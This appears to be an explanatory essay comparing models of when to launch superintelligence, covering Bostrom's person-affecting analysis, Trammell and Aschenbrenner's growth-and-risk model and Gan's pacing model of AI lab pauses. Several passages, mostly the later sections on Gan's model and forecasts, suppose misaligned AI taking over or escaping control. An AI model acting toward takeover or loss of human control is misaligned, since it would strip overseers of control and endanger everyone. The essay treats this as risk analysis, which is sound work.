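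Bostrom's model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. It uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but the true rate is about 0.75%, because most deaths happen in old age. With the true rate, the formula implies that people should launch when the risk falls to 6% rather than 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is then about 20 years instead of 9.4. This is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, but it suggests that the delays in the table are too short for cases like this one.

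### Discounting and the quality of life

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people with a pure time preference of 3% a year. At that rate, an expected 40 years of life is worth about as much as 18 undiscounted years, and an expected 1,400 years is worth about 33, so a life 35 times as long is less than twice as valuable. The table applies his formulas to the choice between launching now and never launching.

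| What a successful launch brings | Highest acceptable risk without discounting | With 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life at today's quality | 97% | 44% |
| 1,400 years, twice as good | 99% | 72% |
| 60 years at today's quality | 33% | 15% |
| 60 years, twice as good | 67% | 58% |

The 97% figure therefore depends on people caring as much about the year 3000 as about next year. Someone who discounts at 3% and expects only 20 extra years would refuse a risk above 15%.

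The effect of discounting depends on when the benefits would come, as it did in the earlier choice between now and never. If superintelligence only made lives longer, most of the benefit would come decades from now, when people would otherwise be dead, so an impatient person would rather wait for a safer launch. If it also made life much better, the benefits would begin right after the launch, and impatience would be a reason to launch sooner.

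When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay without discounting is between 9 and 9.5 years, whether life stays the same or becomes twice or ten times as good. With discounting at 3%, the best delay varies more with how good life becomes.

| Assumptions, with 3% discounting | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Life becomes longer but no better | 11.3 years | 15% |
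| Life becomes twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Life becomes ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% |
| Life becomes twice as good, but extra years matter less and less | 8.4 years | 21% |

The last row assumes that people value ten extra years more if they would otherwise live for 30 years than for 1,390. Bostrom makes the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, an exponent he takes from health economics research.

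This is only a mild aversion to risk. Leaving discounting aside, someone with these preferences would give up a certain 40 more years of life for a coin toss between immediate death and 102 more years. Many people would surely refuse. The research is also a weak guide to gambles over lifespans that nobody has ever had.

### A pause just before the launch

Safety research may go faster once researchers can study the system they are worried about. Bostrom therefore separates the time it takes to build a superintelligence from any pause before deploying it widely. In one scenario, developers can build the system immediately. Research then removes about 30% of the risk in the first 3.6 months and 25% of the remaining risk over the following year. After that, the risk falls by 5% a year for five years and then by 2% a year.

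With the same 3% discount rate and diminishing value of extra years, the best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. When the initial risk is 50%, the 1.3-year pause lowers it to 26%. Waiting another five years would only lower it to about 20%, which is too small a gain to justify the delay.

Bostrom also asks whether people should hurry to reach that point. Suppose developers would normally need five years to build the system, and the 50% risk would fall by 5% a year during that time. If they could skip those years, then in the model they would do so and pause for 1.3 years before launching, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch at a risk of 26% rather than the 20% they would have faced on the normal schedule, because getting the benefits five years earlier is worth more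 to them than the extra safety.

This is consistent with Amodei's view that a slowdown achieves more when AI systems are closer to being dangerous. But the model's result depends mostly on the assumption of an early burst of safety progress. If researchers learned little from the finished system, there would be much less reason to hurry towards it.

During the pause, people may also learn how dangerous the system is. In another version of the model, they don't know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and they run tests that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. They should then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In some scenarios, testing shortens the average pause. The tests can identify an extremely dangerous system, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They also help only if the people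 in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Old against young

Generations have conflicting interests that can't be seen in an average of 40 remaining years. The table shows the same calculations for people with different amounts of time left. The last column uses Bostrom's first timing model, with a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years | If success gives 1,400 years | Best delay, if success gives 1,400 years |
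|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 99% | 4 months |
| 40 | 33% | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 70 | 22% | 95% | 14 years |

If success adds only 20 years of life, a person with 10 years left would gain from a launch with a 50% risk of death, while a person with 70 years left would lose. If success brings 1,400 years, both would rather launch at that risk than never launch, but they would still disagree about when to launch.

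The model understates this disagreement because it gives each person the same chance of dying every year. A five-year-old in a rich country is very unlikely to die in the next 30 years. If the risk of catastrophe started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, it would be about 2% after 30 years, so the child has good reason to wait much longer than 14 years.

Of the future generations on whose behalf others argue about AI, this view counts only today's young people, who have the strongest interest in waiting. Children born during a delay do not count in the decision to wait, but they would be alive at the launch and could die in it. If people made the decision again on the planned launch date, they would have to count those children too. Bostrom worries instead that if the people with influence over the launch are never very old or very ill, each new group of them may find its own reasons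 to put it off.

Bostrom argues that giving priority to people who are badly off favours an earlier launch. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from a disaster and more to gain from success, and many of them may not survive a long wait. Suppose success adds 20 years to each life, and society consists of one person with ten years left and one with 70. Counting their years equally, the highest acceptable risk of disaster is 33%. If the older person's years count double, it rises to 40%. Bostrom says that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

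This argument depends on who counts as badly off. Bostrom disagrees with the view that an 80-year-old is fortunate to have had so many years already. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic disease that will kill them both at 30, and a single dose of a drug that can save one of them. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just because they have lived for less time.

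One could also think that a life is complete at about 70 and that later years add little. The best launch date would then be much later, because the old would gain little from longer lives and the young could lose years they need for a full life. Bostrom thinks this idea attracts people mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

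People also care about their families, so a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a grandchild might want an earlier one for her grandmother's. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. In the example of two people, if each cared about the other's years as much as their own, they would agree to accept a risk of up to 33%, the same limit as when we add up their years.

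### Is this what living people want?

One commenter on the paper pointed out that the simple model would also approve of killing 97% of people today so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Most people would find this monstrous. But the survivors could have children, whereas a 97% risk of extinction would probably leave nobody alive. The commenter concluded that anyone who rejects the killing and cares even slightly about later generations should object even more to taking that risk.

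Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models add some of what it leaves out. He also suggested that killing people in a lottery may be different from allowing technology to progress, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. The distinction between killing and allowing progress seems weak if developers knowingly launch a system that will probably kill everyone. Inequality does separate the lottery from the launch, but it favours the launch only because everybody would die together.

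Other critics say that people alive today want not only long and pleasant lives but also for their children to do well and the world to go on. One commenter added that if earlier generations had followed the paper's reasoning, they would have risked humanity's survival for a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that the paper covers concern for living children, and that the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis of how to minimise existential risk, which he set aside. He also argued that governments in practice come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people.

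Even a modest concern for later generations changes the results considerably. Another commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for everyone who comes later. In the timing model with an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, they could then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4 and launch at a risk of about 6% instead of 19%. But older people would bear most of that sacrifice, since many would die during the extra decade.

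In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström similarly objects to the paper's focus on well-being rather than on what people prefer. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in return for living to 1,000. If he is right, either most people misjudge their own interests or Bostrom's models leave out something people care about. Häggström says that launching AI on the assumption that people misjudge their interests would be a kind of paternalism, which he doesn't support when the launch might kill everyone.

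Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement might be too strict, since it would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. The surgery analogy is weakest on this point, because a patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks only their own life, while a 75-year-old who chose to launch superintelligence would also risk the life of every child. Bostrom told a commenter that one can study which choice would serve people's interests without settling who should make it, and that the real decision will probably come from a process that is neither fully legitimate nor morally ideal.

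Critics also ask why superintelligence should be the only way to live much longer. Ordinary medical research might slow ageing, and some commenters suggested preserving people's brains after death in the hope that later technology could revive them. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify a longer wait, though he thinks it has been slow so far. He says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time, because most people alive today could expect to live that long.

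In Bostrom's scenario where developers can build the system immediately and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the death rate fell to 1 in 1,400 a year without a launch, the best pause would rise to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. But Bostrom treats this as a variation on his main result and doesn't estimate how likely a breakthrough that lowers the death rate this far is. That probability could affect the best launch date as much as the speed of safety research does.

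Bostrom treats the person-affecting view as a possible component of a more plausible view, or one voice in a "moral parliament", rather than the whole truth about ethics. He thinks it is worth working out what the view implies. Häggström calls the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause". He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the one that counts future generations for a later work that may never appear. Bostrom conceded to another critic that people might well quote the paper misleadingly.

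According to the paper, its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. One reason is that in its models a single decision-maker can choose the launch date, whereas real governments and companies can only try to influence it, and their attempts might make the launch more dangerous.

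## Does slowing AI reduce the risk passed to later generations?

Slowing AI makes later generations safer only if it removes more danger than it adds. The comparisons so far have mostly assumed that faster progress brings more risk and that a delay makes AI safer. But a delay can also add danger, because people already live with nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer viruses. Slowing down leaves them exposed to these dangers for longer and may delay technologies that would protect them.

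### State risk and transition risk

*State risk* grows the longer people stay at a given level of technology. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch adds to the overall chance of nuclear war. *Transition risk* comes from moving to the next level, for example by training an AI system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

Suppose AI development must go through a series of steps that take ten years at normal speed. Existing technology carries a state risk of 0.1% a year, and the steps carry a total transition risk of 3%. At normal speed, the state risk adds up to about 1%, for a total risk of about 4%. At half speed, the steps take 20 years, so the state risk doubles to about 2%. The transition risk stays at 3% because the steps are the same, so the total rises to about 5%.

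Slowing down can help if hurrying makes each step more dangerous, perhaps because developers have less time to test one system before building the next. The last column of the table assumes that a step taken twice as fast is twice as dangerous.

| Speed | Years taken | State risk | Total risk if speed doesn't affect the steps | Total risk if faster steps are more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
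| Quarter | 40 | 4% | 7% | 4.75% |
| Half | 20 | 2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Normal | 10 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Double | 5 | 0.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% |

Under the assumption in the last column, the risk is lowest at a little over half the normal speed, and it is higher at quarter speed than with no slowdown.

The example also assumes that the danger ends once AI has passed through all the steps. If life afterwards were just as dangerous, hurrying would only start the next dangerous period sooner, without avoiding any state risk.

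### Why faster growth might be safer

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, December 2025 version) argues that stagnation is risky if any risky technology already exists, although many economic models treat it as perfectly safe. The paper concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer.

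In the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a yearly risk of catastrophe, δ(A), that depends only on the level of technology, A. They add up this risk over all the levels humanity will pass through:

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Ȧ is the speed of progress, so 1/Ȧ is the time people spend at each level. The chance that humanity never suffers a catastrophe of its own making is e^(−X).

If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, X, the yearly risk added up over all future years, is infinite. Catastrophe is then certain eventually, and a burst of faster progress cannot make it more likely. If the yearly risk falls fast enough, X is finite, and people can reduce it by moving through the dangerous levels of technology more quickly. Faster progress may still make the next few years more dangerous, so people living through them could wrongly conclude that it raises the total risk. Trammell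 and Aschenbrenner compare this with sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

This simple model gives no reason to expect the risk to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who divides output between consumption and safety. The yearly risk becomes

δ = δ₀A^α x^β

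where x is the share of output that people consume. More advanced technology raises the risk, and spending more on safety lowers it. At first, people are poor enough that the planner lets them consume everything, so the risk rises as technology advances. Later, extra consumption adds little to their welfare and they have more to lose, so the planner spends more on safety and the risk falls. Economists call this inverted-U pattern a Kuznets curve. Some use it to describe pollution, which may rise as countries industrialise and fall once they can afford to clean up.

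Faster growth then helps because people spend less time at each dangerous level, and because the better future they expect gives the planner reason to protect it more carefully now.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with 2% growth, an η of 1.5 and a current yearly risk of 0.1%, the figure from Stern's review. In this example, the risk rises for about 25 years and then falls. Humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever, and jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

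By the same arithmetic, holding all technology at today's level for two years would lower the chance of survival by only about 0.13 percentage points. The pause would make up for this if it lowered the risk from AI by about 0.2 points. A permanently lower growth rate would do far more damage than a temporary delay, as it would to income. If growth fell to 1% a year forever, people would spend twice as long at every level of technology, and the chance of survival would be 42% at most.

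The risk also falls slowly in this example, eventually by about 0.4% a year. More than half of the total risk comes more than a century from now, so people not yet born would face most of it.

### When faster growth doesn't help

The result requires η to be above 1. If η is 1, which was the median answer in the 2014 survey on discounting, the risk falls so slowly that a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, even under the planner's best policy. If η is below 1, the yearly risk settles at a constant level, and faster growth can shorten humanity's expected future by bringing people to that level sooner. An η above 1 also limits how much welfare people gain from becoming richer, as in Jones's models. When Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument holds, distant generations therefore gain from faster growth mainly because it makes them more likely to exist.

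People must also be able to reduce the yearly risk by keeping their consumption fixed and spending all additional output on safety. In the formula for that risk, this means β is greater than α. Otherwise they could avoid catastrophe only by giving up almost all consumption.

Policy must also keep up with technology. Suppose safety measures bring x down to 1/(1 + t)² in year t however fast technology advances, and the yearly risk is A times x. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk X is 2 and humanity has a 14% chance of surviving. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. The second case resembles the common fear that companies will improve AI systems faster than governments and safety researchers can respond.

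Finally, the effect of speed on the risk of each step in the transition depends on how sharply the yearly risk rises with speed. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the yearly transition risk as proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. Faster progress shortens each step, so the risk per step is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ − 1. When ζ is 1, as in Jones's models, speed has no direct effect on the risk per step. When ζ is 2, as in the last column of the earlier table, doubling the speed doubles that risk, although a planner who expects a richer future might offset some of the increase by spending more on safety.

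2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the paper, quotes a passage from the December 2025 version. According to that passage, if risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, the safest growth rate may be finite, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM concludes that waiting does not eliminate risk and that risk instead "is outrun". That goes further than the quotation supports, since the safest growth rate could be above zero and still be lower than today's.

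Other advocates of faster AI also rely on the model. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, compares progress to climbing a ladder with dangerous rungs and says that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result applies only when everything that affects the risk speeds up together. They accept that speeding up vaccines and discouraging tools for engineering pathogens might reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up all research. If companies speed up AI while safeguards advance at their usual pace, the result doesn't show whether the total risk rises or falls.

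The model also assumes that people remain in control, as *The Economics of p(doom)* notes. After an AI takeover, their willingness to pay for safety would no longer protect them. The paper adds that a lack of coordination could prevent the risk from falling.

### Does wealth buy safety?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growing wealth will end the danger, though he considers the inverted-U argument the best case that it will. *Summary* (Harris 2023) explains Thorstad's objections to an earlier version of Aschenbrenner's model. In that version, consumption drives the risk, but Thorstad thinks technology probably drives the worst real risks. The danger of bioterrorism, for example, grows with people's ability to make and distribute biological materials.

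Thorstad also doubts that more safety work would reduce the danger enough. Protecting the Earth from more asteroids, for example, would require technology to deflect them, but mining companies and armies would probably use the same technology and might make an impact more likely. Even if the model describes the best policy, governments may not follow it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their current model withstands the criticism of the earlier draft. It answers the first objection, because technology now raises the risk directly. The other two still apply, because the model assumes that safety spending can outpace new dangers and that a planner chooses the right amount. The result holds at any discount rate, so the planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future. But the model has only one planner, whereas real governments compete. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic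 Growth*, a forum discussion of a 2019 draft, points out that countries afraid of being conquered may develop dangerous technology no matter how rich they are.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) is more optimistic. It says standard economic models predict that societies will increasingly put safety ahead of growth, and that these models seem consistent with the data. Richer countries do tend to have cleaner air and safer workplaces. But most of those benefits go to their own citizens, whereas, as Leigh pointed out, governments are tempted to leave AI safety to one another.

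### If later centuries stay dangerous

Thorstad also argues that surviving this century is worth less if later centuries are dangerous too. If each century has the same value and humanity faces an extinction risk r in every one, the expected value of the future, measured in centuries, is (1 − r)/r. With a 20% risk per century, it is 4. Halving the risk in this century alone raises it to 4.5, a gain of only half a century. If the risk were 2% in every century, halving it in this one would raise the expected value from 49 to 49.5, the same gain.

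Surviving this century is worth much more if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 1% in each later one, the expected value of the future is 80 centuries, and halving this century's risk adds ten. Thorstad doubts that later risk will be so low, so he thinks reducing extinction risk is one important priority among several.

His argument affects the choice between speed and caution only if the loss from slowing down is temporary. If a slowdown makes only the next generation or two poorer, high later risk favours speed, because fewer later people would exist to benefit from the extra safety. If a slowdown makes every later generation poorer, high later risk reduces the losses from slower progress and from extinction in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the choice.

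Readers of Harris's post objected that Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, which one reader called the main reason most people expect it to end. Another thought it wishful to expect AI to lower every risk to almost zero forever, and calculated that if AI permanently halved a 20% risk per century, the expected value of the future would rise from four centuries to nine, a large gain but not an astronomical one.

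### How much safety must a delay buy?

Binder's rule, described earlier, is to keep waiting as long as each year of delay raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than background risk reduces it.

Suppose launching AI today carries a 5% risk of extinction and the background risk is 0.1% a year. Waiting a year is worthwhile if research removes at least 2% of the launch risk. If the background risk is 1% a year, research has to remove about 19%. These thresholds rise as AI becomes safer, because the same percentage reduction in a smaller risk saves fewer lives.

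The rule also implies that if the background risk never goes away, people should eventually launch AI however dangerous it remains, because otherwise something else will eventually destroy them. That conclusion depends on AI removing the background risk, but advanced AI may add to it, since the systems already in use would also endanger people while they waited for better ones.

### Gan's model of pacing

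Gan's model of 18 months of rapid AI progress includes that danger. In it, an AI lab's computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab uses half of it to build more capable systems, 5% to research safety and the rest to serve customers. Operating the current system creates state risk, and building a stronger one creates transition risk. Safety research reduces both risks in all later systems.

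At full speed, the risk of losing control is 75%, and three-quarters of that risk comes in the last three months, when the systems are most capable and improve fastest.

Gan compares this with a policy of learning first. For 12 months, the lab stops building stronger systems and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it needs only an eighth of it, rather than half, to develop AI at the original speed. It uses the rest for safety research. Customers get nothing until month 30.

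This policy lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan's central estimate. If the central estimate is right, the chance falls to 2%. Customers lose everything they would have received in the first two years, but only 13% of the value of the services over five years, because that value grows so quickly.

A less strict version of the policy, in which the lab learns for 7.5 months and then keeps serving customers, loses only 4.1% of services over five years. It leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe if the central estimate of productivity is right. The loss of services also depends on how quickly AI would have advanced. If development would have taken 36 months instead of 18, the stricter policy would lose 43% of services over five years.

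In this model, customers lose out during the delay, but later generations lose nothing. Once the delayed lab catches up, it provides the same services it would have provided anyway. This is because Gan assumes that AI stops improving at the same level with or without the delay. If AI kept improving beyond that level, a year's delay could also leave later generations with less advanced AI than they would otherwise have had.

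### Nobody has measured the key number

Gan has no measurements of how much danger safety research removes, so the paper relies on the judgements of the AI Futures Project. In that group's worked example, the risk falls from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors enforce a limit on it. Gan treats this system of assessment as if it were a 12-month pause, and calculates that a month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3% of all later danger to produce that fall. We therefore can't use the model to test whether a pause would work, because Gan assumes that one does.

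Other forecasters think the danger is much smaller. Gan cites Samotsvety Forecasting, which put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10% and the rest of the model stayed the same, learning first would lower it to about 0.6%. That would still be a large improvement, but it depends just as much on safety research being productive.

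Suppose regulators promise to keep the danger below about 1.6% a month for each of three companies and to delay no advance in AI by more than a year. Gan calculates that no policy can keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as his central estimate.

If safety research achieved nothing, some ways of slowing AI would increase the risk of catastrophe. Cutting the share of computing power used to build stronger systems from 50% to 7.7% would raise the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because people would spend longer with dangerous systems. Making labs rely on 21-month-old models for their AI research would raise it by 16.8 percentage points.

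The effect of a pause also depends on how a lab uses its computing power. The AI Futures Project's list of options includes a pause in which all computing power is used to serve customers. In Gan's model, researchers learn at half their usual speed during such a pause, but at more than twice their usual speed if the lab moves the computing power from capability research to safety research.

Gan's results partly support Amodei's view that a slowdown achieves more when AI is stronger. If the productivity of safety research tripled over the 18 months and half of what researchers learned early became useless, a 12-month pause would work best if it began after about nine months. It would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 48 points, compared with 45 for a pause at the beginning. If everything researchers learned early stayed useful, starting immediately would be better, even if their productivity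 still tripled.

### Can people undo a pause?

There is good reason to wait when the evidence is poor, because people can later lift an unnecessary pause but cannot undo extinction. This argument is weaker if the pause might be hard to end. Investors might leave, as wolajacy predicts, or officials might keep extending the pause because they would get more blame for a disaster than for lost benefits.

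Suppose launching AI now has a 90% chance of success, and success would make life ten times as good. If a pause has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent ban, it has to raise the chance of a successful launch by about 4.2 percentage points to be worthwhile, even if the delay does no harm. With a 1% chance of a permanent ban, 0.8 points is enough.

But a ban need not be permanent, because later generations could lift it. If it lasted a century and humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years, an improvement of only about 0.04 percentage points would offset a 5% chance of a ban. Humanity might not survive that century, though. If it faced a background risk of 0.1% a year that safe AI would have removed, the necessary improvement would rise to about half a percentage point.

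Unused computing power might also build up during a pause. At the rate of growth in Gan's model, a lab would have 16 times as much computing power after two years, enough to make its research four times as fast. The AI Futures Project warns that if an international agreement left computing power unused, AI could advance extremely quickly once the agreement ended.

In Gan's model, however, this rapid catching up makes people safer. The earlier result, that a pause adds danger if researchers learn nothing, assumes that computing power doesn't grow. If it does grow, a 12-month pause at the beginning lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even then, because the lab afterwards spends less time with its most dangerous systems. This holds only if transition risk rises no more than in proportion to speed. If it rises more steeply, the period after a pause could be the most dangerous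 of all. Governments could reduce that danger by lifting the pause gradually, provided companies and rival countries accepted the limits.

A pause also gives rivals time to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan's model includes this only as a limit on the length of a delay and doesn't cover what happens if the rival takes the lead. If the rival is less careful, later generations could inherit a greater danger than if the leader had never paused. Bostrom, whose models often favour a short pause just before launch, warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good".
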